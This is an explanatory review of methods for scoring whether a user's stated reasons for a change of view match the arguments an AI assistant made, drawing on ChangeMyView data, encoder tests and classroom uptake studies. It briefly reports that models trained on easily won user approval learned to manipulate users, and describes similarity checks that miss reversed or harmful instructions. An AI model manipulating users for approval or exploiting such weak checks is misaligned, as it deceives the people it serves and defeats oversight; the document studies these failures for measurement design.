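# Automated scoring of whether a user's stated reasons match the arguments in a conversation

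## What the score measures

After a conversation with an AI assistant, a person sometimes reports a change of view and gives reasons for it. A program scores those reasons by comparing them with the transcript and returning a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the two agree. Researchers might use the score to study persuasion, and developers might use it to decide when an assistant earns a reward in training.

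People's stated reasons are easy to collect. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), US adults who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a GPT-4 model and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In the standard version of the first study, the average fell from 80.5 to 69.6. People whose rating had dropped then explained in a sentence or two what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, coded 584 of these answers for 15 attributes, such as whether the person mentioned facts and logic or complained of bias. This coding shows what kinds of things people mention, but not whether the AI had presented the particular fact a person cites, which a matching score would check. Nobody seems to have published a test of a scorer on exactly this task, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks.

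### Why ask for reasons

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to help people revise mistaken views, and rewards it whenever a user reports changing their mind. Reporting this takes almost no effort, so a user who says "You're right" may have been persuaded by an argument, or may just be being polite or want to end the conversation.

Researchers who label conversations already have to distinguish agreement from a change of belief. The labelling rubric in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, counts "I'm convinced now" as a change of belief, but not "Good point" or "That makes sense". *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals, modifications of a view, and concessions, where someone grants a good point but keeps their opinion. These distinctions help, but a user can also type "I'm convinced now" without having changed their mind.

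People also report shifts that good arguments didn't cause. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots, and the researchers read opinion changes from the logs. Opinions changed for 31% of people who talked to a balanced chatbot, 33% with one that reinforced their view, and 59% with one that always disagreed. The disagreeing chatbot presumably also offered more counterarguments, so its higher rate doesn't prove that people agreed without being persuaded. But the 33% is hard to explain by counterarguments. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) likewise found that initial disagreement often prompted people to change their answers, especially in live exchanges and with bots. A model rewarded for reported shifts would get credit for all of these changes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when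 Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on easily won approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate those users.

The designer asks the user for reasons as well as a verdict. There is a precedent in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who mark a comment as having changed their view must explain why, and Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) collected about 36,000 of these explanations in *What Gets Echoed?*.

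An explanation is the user's own account, written after the conversation, of why their view changed. A reason is one separable claim in the explanation, and an argument is one separable claim that the assistant made in support of a conclusion. A reason and an argument match when they have the same meaning. A bare "you're right" contains no reasons, so it gets no credit, which is the main attraction of the scheme.

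### Three questions that one number can blur

For any single reason in a user's explanation, one can ask whether the assistant made that claim in the conversation, whether the explanation states the claim correctly, and whether the claim changed the user's mind.

The transcript is direct evidence of whether the assistant made the claim and whether the user reports it correctly, but it does not record what the user was thinking. An argument has a causal role if it helped change the user's view, whether or not the user cites it. A user can also sincerely cite an argument that had no effect, since people may not know their own reasons. Atkinson and colleagues describe their material as "self-described reasons for persuasion" and distinguish it from the factors that drive persuasion.

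The score does not measure whether the claim is true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in measuring the factual accuracy of machine-written text. It records whether a chosen source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true in general. Here the source is the transcript, so if the assistant invents a statistic and the user repeats it faithfully, the match is perfect.

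A single score can conflate whether a point came up in a conversation with whether it was stated correctly. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests language models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. After the conversation, the patient answers six standard questions, and a grader marks each answer correct, partially correct or incorrect against the discharge note. These marks mainly measure correctness. The benchmark also has a checklist of 21 topics, for which the grader must answer "no" if the conversation either never covered the topic or contradicted the note. Someone who sees only the "no" cannot tell which happened. A matching score has the same defect, because a low value can mean that the assistant never made the argument or that the user garbled it.

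### An invented conversation

A user says that expanding nuclear power is too dangerous. The assistant answers with argument A1: "Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power." The user asks about waste, and the assistant gives A2: "A year's waste from one reactor fits in a few casks." The user then says, "I think I was wrong." The assistant closes with A3: "Reactors also run at night and in still weather."

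The user's "I think I was wrong" is the shift point, the first turn at which a change of view is measured or stated. The user may have changed their mind earlier, perhaps right after A1, and asked about waste only as a last check.

A1 has good support. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) estimates that a European town of 150,000 people, using one terawatt-hour a year, would lose at least 25 people a year to coal power and one every 33 years to nuclear. A2 has weaker support. The What is Nuclear? article *How much CO₂ is avoided by each individual cask of nuclear waste?* calculates that a typical storage cask holds fuel that has produced about 4 billion kilowatt-hours. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running nearly all year produces roughly twice that, so two casks would hold its spent fuel, the used rods removed from the reactor. But such a reactor also generates 200 to 350 cubic metres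 of less radioactive waste a year, according to the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources. "A year's waste" is therefore too broad, but a user who repeats A2 word for word still matches the transcript.

### From an explanation to a number

The general procedure has four steps. The program splits the explanation into reasons, r. It splits the assistant's turns into arguments, a. For every pair it computes a match value m(r, a), from 0 for unrelated or contradictory claims to 1 for the same claim. Then it keeps the best match for each reason and averages:

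share of reasons found = (1 / number of reasons) × Σ over r of [ max over a of m(r, a) ]

Scorers differ mainly in how they obtain m. An overlap measure computes it from shared words or from the similarity of vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences in a language model. An attribution checker is a model trained to decide whether a source text supports a claim. A language-model judge is a general model prompted to grade the explanation against the transcript. Checkers and judges often process the whole transcript at once instead of splitting it into arguments, but they approximate the same comparison.

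Averaging in the other direction gives a different quantity:

share of arguments recalled = (1 / number of arguments) × Σ over a of [ max over r of m(r, a) ]

In text evaluation, the share of reasons found is called precision, and the share of arguments recalled is called recall. *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2020) describes the same pair for BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, once in each direction. In the nuclear example, a user who correctly restates A1 and gives no other reason has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third.

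In real conversations the gap is much wider. Costello and colleagues extracted about 26 factual claims per conversation from the AI's side of their standard dialogue. A user who accurately states two of them has recalled about 8%. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because about a quarter of the distinct claims in that study were not evidence for either side (one was that the same hospital received Kennedy and later Oswald), and a sensible splitter would not count those as arguments. Even so, an honest short answer will always score badly on recall, so a designer who wants to check reasons rather than test memory will use the share of the user's reasons that appear in the conversation.

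Counting only precision has its own drawback. Min and colleagues, whose measure does the same, say that a text with fewer facts may score higher. For example, one safe sentence scores higher than four sentences of which one is muddled. A reply like "you're right" gives no reasons, so the formula divides by zero and the designer has to set the score to 0 by hand.

Min and colleagues split text into single facts because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the result then depends on the splitter, and gives "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" as an example of too little splitting. The whole sentence is wrong because Babbage was English, but it is half right if nationality and profession are scored separately. Explanations also contain material that isn't a reason, such as thanks, and a splitter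 that keeps it will lower the average.

*FActScore* also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact has equal weight, and that the pieces of the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well, and their annotators agreed on 88 to 96% of labels. A persuasive conversation fits them less well. Assistants repeat themselves and qualify what they said earlier. A user who writes "mostly the coal deaths, and I suppose the waste thing" is giving the two reasons unequal weight, but the average counts them equally.

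The match step also produces errors. In key point analysis, a similar task, a program assigns free-text arguments to a short list of summary statements. *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020) reports that 75% of the assignments were right with five key points per topic and 79% with ten. It argues, reasonably, that such errors do little harm when the aim is to see which points are common in a crowd: if 10% of comments are assigned to a key point and only half of them belong there, 5% of comments still make that point. The errors matter more when scoring one user's explanation, because a single wrong match can determine the whole score.

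A raw score also needs a baseline. Any explanation about nuclear safety will resemble any transcript about nuclear safety to some degree, and because the formula keeps the best match, a longer transcript is more likely to contain a good match by chance. A shuffled-transcript control estimates how high scores get by chance by scoring each explanation against other users' transcripts, preferably on the same topic.

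### Five explanations and what an ideal scorer would make of them

Suppose the user in the nuclear conversation gives one of these explanations.

| Name | What the user writes | Did the assistant make the claim? | Correct as stated? | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | "Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power." | Yes, A1 | Yes | Possible |
| REVERSED | "Nuclear power kills far more people per unit of electricity than coal." | No, though A1 makes the comparison | No | Unclear |
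| PARAPHRASE | "Atomic plants cost fewer lives than burning fossil fuel for the same energy." | Yes, A1 | Yes, a little broadly | Possible |
| LATE | "Reactors also run at night and in still weather." | Yes, A3 | Yes | Not in the shift the user first stated |
| OUTSIDE | "My sister works at such a plant and is not worried." | No | Nothing to compare | Possible |

COPY should get a full match because the assistant said it and the user repeats it accurately. It is also an echo, a reuse of the transcript's wording with or without understanding. The user may have pasted the sentence without thinking about it, so a designer who wants evidence of understanding needs another measure besides the match.

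REVERSED uses exactly the same words as A1 but should get no match. It is also a strange reason for becoming less afraid of nuclear power, so a human reader would probably guess that the user made a mistake. An ideal scorer would label it a contradiction of A1, to distinguish it from a claim that never came up.

PARAPHRASE, the same claim in different words, should score as high as COPY. But A1 is about coal, while the user said fossil fuel. The wider claim is true, since Our World in Data puts nuclear deaths 99.7% below those from oil and 97.6% below those from gas, but that doesn't show that the assistant made it. A strictly literal scorer could reasonably reject the match. That seems too strict for most purposes, because people generalise when they summarise, but the designer still has to decide how much generalisation to allow.

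LATE is a late reason, meaning that its argument first appears after the user's view has shifted. Its content fully matches A3, so marking it down for content would be a mistake. An ideal scorer would also consider that A3 comes after the user says "I think I was wrong". A3 cannot have caused the change the user had already announced, though it may have made a hesitant change firmer. A single statement in the transcript does not show how firm the user's view was at that point.

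OUTSIDE should get no match, and the zero means only that the assistant never said it. The sister may be the real reason, or the reason the user was ready to listen to A1. Some experiments allow for such cases. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who updated an opinion could tick that they had thought more on their own, or had found new information outside the experiment. People in groups that included a bot ticked "new information" more often than the control group, and the paper suggests that some of them may have meant facts the bot had cited. If so, users who say a reason came from elsewhere are not always right, and a scorer should look for a match before accepting what they say.

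## Observed explanations: what people write after changing their minds

Designers who penalize copied wording, or require users to recall everything the assistant argued, are guessing how honest people write. The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView is a good place to check that guess, because thousands of its users have publicly explained why they changed their minds.

### The delta and what comes with it

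According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), an early study of the forum, people who post there "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". When a comment changes a poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ, a common symbol for change) and the required explanation. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a leaderboard of the users who have earned the most.

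In *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022), only about 1% of roughly 5.8 million replies to 100,170 posts earned a delta. A poster can give more than one. Someone who argued that the law shouldn't treat massive companies and local businesses the same gave deltas to three replies, each with a different argument: a clear definition of "large" and "small" would be hard to write, the law already treats the two differently, and the proposed fix would probably hurt the people the poster wanted to help.

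Each delta is attached to one comment, so researchers can match the original view with the comment that changed it and the explanation. An AI transcript doesn't mark which passage an explanation refers to. If a user talks to an assistant for ten turns and then writes "the thing about coal", the scorer has to find the relevant passage.

Atkinson and colleagues collected these triples from January 2013 to January 2019. They kept only explanations by original posters, dropped triples with deleted text, and ignored anything else the two people wrote to each other. Their training, validation and test sets add up to 37,718 triples, slightly more than the 36,000 in their abstract. In the training set, posts average 299 words, persuasive comments 218 and explanations 80.

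In one example, a poster complains that most hit musicians are bad because their songs are repetitive, the lyrics are generic, and the artists often don't write them. The winning commenter first argues that children and teenagers need simple songs, because appreciating music means learning to recognise patterns. Several paragraphs later, the commenter says that people use music for different purposes, such as dancing or falling asleep, and that pop is very good for some of them. The poster explains, "I guess I never really looked at it as music serving different purposes." The poster also returns to one of the original complaints, conceding that an artist needn't write the song, but doesn't mention the argument about children and teenagers.

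Other explanations are messier. One poster defended the slow computer-controlled characters that players have to escort in some video games. A commenter answered that the real annoyance is having no easy way to match the character's pace, and suggested letting players select the same speed. In the explanation, the poster wrote that this was fully convincing at first, but then objected that walking at the character's pace would be just as annoying, since the player would still know they could go faster. The poster gave the delta anyway because the commenter might be right.

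A matching score would find few of this person's reasons in the conversation, because most of the claims in the explanation are objections to the comment. A low score may be fair if the designer wants evidence of a firm change of mind, but the poster isn't making anything up.

### How much of an explanation is echo

Atkinson and colleagues count a word in an explanation as an echo if it also appears in the post or the comment. They first reduce words to their stems, so "purpose" and "purposes" count as the same word. On average, 59.8% of the words in an explanation also appear in the post or the comment, while 39.0% of the words in a persuasive comment also appear in the post it answers. The difference remains when they leave out quoted passages, and also when they leave out stopwords (very common words like "the" and "have").

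The comparison isn't quite even, because someone writing an explanation has two earlier texts to overlap with, about 517 words on average, while a commenter has only the post. Some of the gap would therefore arise by chance. A shuffled control would show how much of the 59.8% comes from ordinary English and a shared topic, but Atkinson and colleagues don't report one.

They also report that the words most likely to reappear in explanations are unusually common or unusually rare, as are those most likely to reappear in a comment answering a post. The pattern disappeared when they compared posts with other posts chosen at random. This suggests that, for an overlap measure, a shared rare word is better evidence of a real connection than a shared common one.

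The count also misses paraphrase. In the nuclear example, "atomic plants cost fewer lives" shares hardly any content words with "coal kills far more people", so a stem count would find little reuse even though the argument is the same. The 59.8% covers only wording, so the share of ideas that posters take from the discussion could well be higher.

### Predicting which words come back

The figure of 59.8% starts from the explanation and traces its words back. Atkinson and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from the discussion and predicting which of its words the explanation would contain. For every distinct stem w in the post or the comment, the correct answer is

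y(w) = 1 if w appears in the explanation, and 0 otherwise.

Only about 15% of the stems are labeled 1. This is consistent with the higher figure because the discussion is much longer than the explanation. The two figures parallel precision and recall for reasons, and honest people score far lower on recall here too.

In their explanations, posters reuse 13.5% of the words that appear only in the comment and 8.6% of those that appear only in their own post, which is consistent with people reporting something they got from the other person. But words that appear in both texts are the easiest to predict, and features describing how the post and the comment relate were nearly as useful for content words as the full set of 66 features. A good part of the vocabulary that explanations share with comments may therefore have come from the poster. In a conversation about nuclear power, for example,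 the user's explanation will contain the word "nuclear" whatever the assistant argued.

The paper also reports that words later in a post or comment are more likely to reappear in the explanation, especially words from the post. It suggests that people summarise at the end of a post and put their strongest points last in a comment. The direction of this effect should be treated with some care, because the supplement defines a word's location as the percentage of words that come after it, and read literally, that would make a high value mean early. Location is also measured within a single post or comment, so the result has no bearing on arguments that an assistant introduces in a later turn.

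To judge their predictions, Atkinson and colleagues used a measure called F1. Plain accuracy would be misleading, since a model that always answers "not echoed" would be right about 85% of the time. F1 combines precision, here the share of predicted words that the poster really reused, with recall, the share of reused words that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

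It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both parts are high. A model that always predicts "not echoed" scores 0 because it identifies none of the reused words.

For content words, the best F1 was 0.286, compared with 0.116 for a baseline that labels words as echoed at random 15% of the time. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.286 would mean that two in seven of the words the model predicted were correct and that it found two in seven of the echoed words. Stopwords were much easier to predict, with an F1 of 0.600 compared with 0.205 for the baseline.

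The random scores also give a rough estimate of how often explanations repeat each kind of word from the discussion. A random guesser's precision equals the true rate of echo, b, and its recall is 0.15, so its F1 is 2 × 0.15 × b / (0.15 + b). Solving for b gives about 9% for content words and 32% for stopwords, which means a sincere explanation leaves out roughly nine in ten of the distinct content words in the discussion.

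The low F1 suggests that a designer would struggle to list in advance the key words a good explanation should contain. These models were trained on tens of thousands of examples and given the whole discussion, yet they mostly failed to predict which content words a poster would pick. They date from 2019, and a current language model might do better. But I would be surprised if people's choices became fully predictable, since a poster's reasons depend partly on what they already knew.

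Atkinson and colleagues also trained a model to write explanations. For the post about escort missions, the output of one version was only thanks and a remark that it hadn't thought of it that way. Another version, which also used the word features, copied more from its source, and its output said it was convinced that "there is a difference between escort and escort". That sentence is meaningless, but it would presumably score higher than the thanks on a count of shared words.

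### What honest echo does to penalties

To catch pasted answers, a designer might mark down any explanation that takes more than half its words from the transcript. At the forum's rate, the average sincere explanation would be marked down. Penalizing only long verbatim passages would be gentler, but the designer couldn't set the limit from counts of single words, which don't show how often honest posters repeat a whole sentence. Some posters also quote the line they are answering, which is honest.

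Requiring full coverage would fail honest posters too, since an 80-word explanation can't restate a 218-word comment in detail. In the standard dialogue that Costello and colleagues tested, the AI wrote about 1,226 words. Atkinson and colleagues cite a review by Tim Miller, who says people explain an event by picking one or two causes from very many. The music example fits this, and "one or two" is a reasonable expectation, but nobody has counted the separate reasons in the forum's explanations.

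The rate of echo may also differ after a chat. A forum user writes directly below the comment and can reread it, while a survey participant may have to answer from memory on a new page, which would probably reduce the echo. A designer would need to measure the normal rate under the conditions in which users write.

### Explanations after conversations with an AI

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected the kind of text that such a measurement needs, in a study of 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults. Each person discussed one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with one AI model in four weekly sessions of ten turns. After every session, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and wrote at least 50 words.

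Participants answered the question "What do you think now about the topic", so they could respond fully by giving their current view, without explaining why it had changed or mentioning anything the AI said. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, still call the answer a "textual explanation" in their abstract. They measured its length, vocabulary variety and emotional tone, and used these as possible predictors of people's ratings. Neither paper reports comparing the answers with the transcripts, but session identifiers link the two, so other researchers could make the comparison.

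Researchers would have to clean the answers before scoring them. One sample answer in the data paper defines climate change, explains the role of human activity, and lists causes in bullet points. It reads like an encyclopedia entry or a chatbot's reply, perhaps pasted in to reach the 50-word minimum. If the assistant had also mentioned fossil fuels and deforestation, a scorer could find many matches even though the answer doesn't explain why this person's view changed.

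Making the text optional creates a different problem, because some responses then have no explanation. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that 63.5% of 4,318 responses included one. The researchers removed 14 of the 1,542 participants because their texts were long and a detector flagged them as machine-written. They found the human answers short and varied. They then classified the explanations by whether people referred to the information the experiment had shown them and whether they accepted it. This is close to a matching score, but it compares explanations with displayed information about a moral dilemma, not with arguments from a conversation.

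Another study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), collects explanations inside the chat by telling participants to say briefly where they stand before they end each conversation, even if their opinion hasn't changed. A scorer should compare these statements only with what the assistant wrote beforehand. The assistant may well repeat the user's closing statement in its reply, and a scorer that searched the whole transcript would count the repetition as a source.

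Costello and colleagues asked people what they had found persuasive, a question that suits a matching score better. They also asked people whose belief hadn't fallen why they weren't persuaded. About 5% of the people whose belief fell mentioned that a large conspiracy would be impossible to hide, a reason specific enough to look for in a transcript. The researchers had both these answers and a list of the AI's claims, which a matching score would compare, but they analysed them separately.

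An indirect check shows that people's answers reflect, at least on average, what kind of conversation they had. When the AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning, only 5.2% of answers mentioned evidence or logic, compared with 34.5% in the other versions of the experiment. Part of the difference may come from the question, however. Beliefs fell less in the version without facts, so more people there were probably explaining why they had not been persuaded.

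Individual answers were less dependable. Some people whose belief hadn't fallen said they already agreed with the AI, when it had disagreed with them. Others rated their belief slightly lower but denied that the AI had persuaded them, and a few reported a mistake with the slider. GPT-4o also made errors, such as recording praise for the AI's evidence when the person had mentioned evidence only to deny it. A scorer could make the same mistake with a reason that reverses the assistant's claim.

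### Who writes on the forum, and for whom

Forum explanations come from an unusual group. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have volunteered to hear the other side, unlike someone who asks an AI assistant for help with an essay and ends up in an argument about nuclear power. The collection also includes only those who changed their minds and gave a delta.

A poster's explanation is a public reply to the person who made the argument, and it often includes thanks. The poster may repeat the commenter's words partly to be gracious, which would make echoing more common than in a private survey.

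ChangeMyView's rules, as quoted in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), ask users to award a delta if they have "acknowledged/hinted" that their view has changed in some way. Since a delta requires an explanation, this may push some posters to give reasons for a shift they would otherwise have left vague. However, *Change My View?* argues that deltas almost certainly miss smaller changes, because the poster alone decides and the only options are yes and no. Researchers still use deltas as the correct answer. For example, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tests whether language models can predict them.

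The hardest problem is that nobody has an independent record of what changed the poster's view, so a delta may credit the wrong comment. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated a language model, and 73 of them reported a change of opinion. Shifts were most common when the model encouraged people to consider real organisations or sources, but people rated its personal stories as the most persuasive. One participant called a message persuasive and then held their original view more firmly.

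## Overlap measures compared with human raters

People who can't say what changed their minds may still be able to repeat what the assistant told them. The scorers that need the least computation measure this repetition by counting shared words or comparing vectors. Education researchers have compared such scores with expert ratings of how teachers reply to students. This is the closest tested equivalent of comparing a user's explanation with an assistant's argument.

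### Counting shared words

Most word counts leave out punctuation and stopwords. Let R be the set of content words left in a reason and A the set left in an argument. The share of words reused is

share reused = |R ∩ A| / |R|

where |R ∩ A| is the number of words that appear in both. This is precision at the level of words, and dividing by |A| instead gives recall. ROUGE, a family of measures for machine-written summaries, began as recall of this kind: ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words.

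Jaccard similarity divides by the number of different words in the two texts together:

Jaccard = |R ∩ A| / |R ∪ A|

It falls whenever one text has words that the other lacks.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also takes account of word order. It computes the share of the reason's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that appear in the argument (p₁ to p₄) and combines them:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

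Here b is a penalty for a reason that is shorter than the argument, and otherwise equals 1.

In the nuclear example, argument A1 was "Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power." Its seven content words are coal, kills, people, unit, electricity, nuclear and power. COPY and REVERSED contain the same seven, but REVERSED swaps coal and nuclear power. PARAPHRASE ("Atomic plants cost fewer lives than burning fossil fuel for the same energy") has eight content words, none of which appear in A1.

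| Explanation | Share reused | Jaccard | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| REVERSED | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OUTSIDE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The BLEU column uses all the words, since dropping stopwords would break up the phrases. REVERSED contains all 12 of A1's words, and 9 of its 11 word pairs, 7 of its 10 triples and 6 of its 9 runs of four appear in A1, so getting the argument backwards lowers its score by only about a fifth. A user who wrote "Coal kills more people than nuclear power" would score 0, because this shortened wording shares no run of four words with A1. Some versions of BLEU replace the zero with a small number, but the score is still far below REVERSED's.

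PARAPHRASE also gets the same score as OUTSIDE, the remark about the user's sister. A word count can't distinguish an honest restatement from a reason that the assistant never gave. Counting stems wouldn't help, because "atomic" and "nuclear" don't share a stem.

The example is extreme, but some evidence suggests the pattern is common. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared short instructions with reversed versions and with faithful rewrites. The natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and the full rewrites about 0.06. This is because reversing a sentence often takes only a word or two, while a full rewrite replaces most of the words. One model wrote these texts in a single style, so the exact figures may not apply to people's explanations.

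### What sentence vectors repair

An encoder is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector, often several hundred numbers long. Its training gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. A scorer then compares the vector r for a reason with the vector a for an argument by their cosine:

cosine(r, a) = (r · a) / (‖r‖ × ‖a‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths means only their direction affects the cosine. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1.

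This should help PARAPHRASE a lot. "Atomic" and "nuclear" appear in similar contexts, so an encoder gives them similar representations even though they share no sequence of letters. But opposites appear in similar contexts too. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a popular encoder, MPNet, to compare several sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

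Training the encoder on sentences paired with hedged and negated versions improved this. The hoax sentence's score fell to 0.39, and the agreeing sentence's score rose to 0.85. But the retrained encoder got worse at some other tasks. Its average score on tests of finding relevant documents fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

Newer encoders have the same weakness. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity and added a negated copy of the first sentence. For the most similar pairs, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its near-paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases. But for pairs that people considered roughly equivalent, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

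REVERSED swaps two things without using negation. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 encoders on changes like turning "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The swapped sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase in about 21% of cases, compared with 29% for negations and 31% for sentences with a word replaced by its opposite.

Encoders got four in five swaps right, but they do much worse when shared words can't help them. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, selected pairs from a later version of this collection so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases shared equally many words, then measured how often a random paraphrase outscored a random non-paraphrase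 (0.5 is chance). Most encoders scored only 0.55 to 0.65. When a language model read both sentences together, a simple classifier applied to its internal state scored 0.90 to 0.96.

Encoders did better in Frias's test. With word overlap held equal, the two best separated reversals from paraphrases at 0.79 to 0.90 on the same scale. But the test had only ten pairs of each kind, and its reversals typically changed or added a word, while the PAWS pairs mostly rearrange the same words. REVERSED is a rearrangement, so Deng's lower figures are probably the better guide to it.

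A stricter cutoff can't solve this. Frias examined a working system that was supposed to detect when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original. It raised an alarm if the cosine between the two was below 0.60, and it missed all 56 harmful changes. One of them turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the cosine was 0.96. Some faithful rewrites had cosines as low as 0.87, so a cutoff high enough to catch that change would have rejected them too.

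Frias also tested a component of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The component accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. A matching scorer would use cosine similarity in much the same way, with an argument from the transcript as the reference.

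### Expert ratings of teachers' replies

Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, studied how much a teacher's reply builds on what a student has just said. Education researchers call this uptake. The student's remark corresponds to the assistant's argument, and the teacher's reply corresponds to the user's explanation.

The remarks came from maths lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in New England, recorded between 2010 and 2013. Demszky and colleagues discarded remarks of fewer than five words, because a reply can't build much on a remark like "yes", and sampled 2,246 exchanges from the rest. Each exchange was rated by three of thirteen experts, all with experience in teaching or in rating lessons. They rated it low, mid or high according to how well the teacher showed that they were following the student.

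One student said, "There's not enough seeds." The teacher repeated this and asked how the student could tell right away that an answer like 128 made no sense. Raters marked this as high. When another student said, "Because the base of it is a hexagon," the teacher called on someone else, and raters marked this as low.

The raters often disagreed. When Demszky and colleagues compared each rater with the average of the other two, the mean correlation was 0.474. This is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the exchanges in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The same statistic shows how well each automatic measure followed the raters' average:

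| Measure | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of the student's words that the teacher reuses | 0.523 |
| Word vectors, each student word paired with its closest match | 0.518 |
| BLEU | 0.510 |
| Jaccard | 0.450 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.448 |
| Share of the teacher's words that come from the student | 0.440 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.424 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.390 |
| Longest sequence of shared text | 0.283 |

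The two sentence encoders, Sentence-BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder, both did worse than a plain count of reused words. Demszky and colleagues suggest that it matters little what a teacher adds. In the seeds example, the teacher reuses the student's main words and then asks a long question. That question lowers the Jaccard score and probably moves the reply's vector away from that of the student's remark, but raters see it as a sign of good listening. The encoders date from 2018 and 2019, so newer ones might do better.

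The measures were compared with an average of three ratings, which smooths out some of the disagreement, while the agreement figure of 0.474 compares one person's ratings with those of two others. The higher figure of 0.523 therefore doesn't show that the measure did better than the raters. A model that Demszky and colleagues trained directly on part of the ratings reached 0.618 on the rest, so the measures still had room for improvement.

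The best word-count measure in the table divides by the number of words in the student's remark, which makes it a measure of recall. Its precision counterpart, the share of the teacher's words that come from the student, reached only 0.440. Recall could also make sense for matching one reason with one argument, where the argument is a sentence long, but not for matching against a whole transcript, because sincere people leave most of it out when they state their reasons.

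A high uptake rating also requires less than a match. The teacher who asked about the seeds built on the student's remark instead of only restating it. The correlations are therefore evidence that word reuse tracks whether someone is responding to a particular remark, in a setting where teachers had no reason to copy words for a score. They can't show how often a measure of word reuse would fail to distinguish A1 from its reverse.

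### Telling the true reply from a random one

Word counts miss replies that depend on a remark without repeating its words. To include these, Demszky and colleagues built a measure called pointwise Jensen-Shannon divergence (pJSD). It is based on whether a classifier, given a student's remark and a teacher's reply, can tell if the reply really followed that remark.

They took about 259,000 real exchanges from classrooms, online tutoring and recorded telephone conversations. For each remark, they also drew three random replies from the same collection. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to estimate the probability f(t, s) that reply t actually followed remark s. A teacher's "Great answer!" could follow almost anything, so the model can do little better than guess whether it was the real reply, but "Why? How did you know it was composite?" fits few remarks besides one about composite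 numbers.

The corresponding formula, with t′ for a random reply and "avg" for the average over such replies, is

pJSD(t, s) = log 2 + ½ × [ log f(t, s) + avg log(1 − f(t′, s)) ]

If the classifier is guessing, every f is 0.5 and the result is 0. Suppose instead that it gives the true reply a probability of 0.9 and each random reply 0.1. Then the result is about 0.59, close to the maximum of log 2, or 0.69. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign in front of the bracket, which would reward a confused classifier. This looks like a slip and shouldn't affect the results, because the scores in practice are the values of f.)

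The correlation with the ratings was 0.540 for pJSD and 0.523 for word reuse. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and on this evidence alone a designer could reasonably choose word reuse, which needs no training. The more interesting difference is that pJSD picks up paraphrases. For example, when one student described multiplication as taking nine and adding it up again and again, the teacher answered, "Okay, so repeated addition," a paraphrase much like the one in the nuclear example.

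In the classroom exchanges where the two measures disagreed most, pJSD was significantly better at recognising replies that asked the student to elaborate. The difference for reformulations was in the same direction, but this comparison included only 67 exchanges. A larger check used the telephone conversations, which already had labels for different kinds of reply. In these conversations, pJSD gave higher scores than word reuse did to reformulations, answers, acknowledgements and cases where one speaker finished the other's sentence. The two measures scored plain repetition about equally. The classifier had been trained on some of these conversations, so this check is not fully independent.

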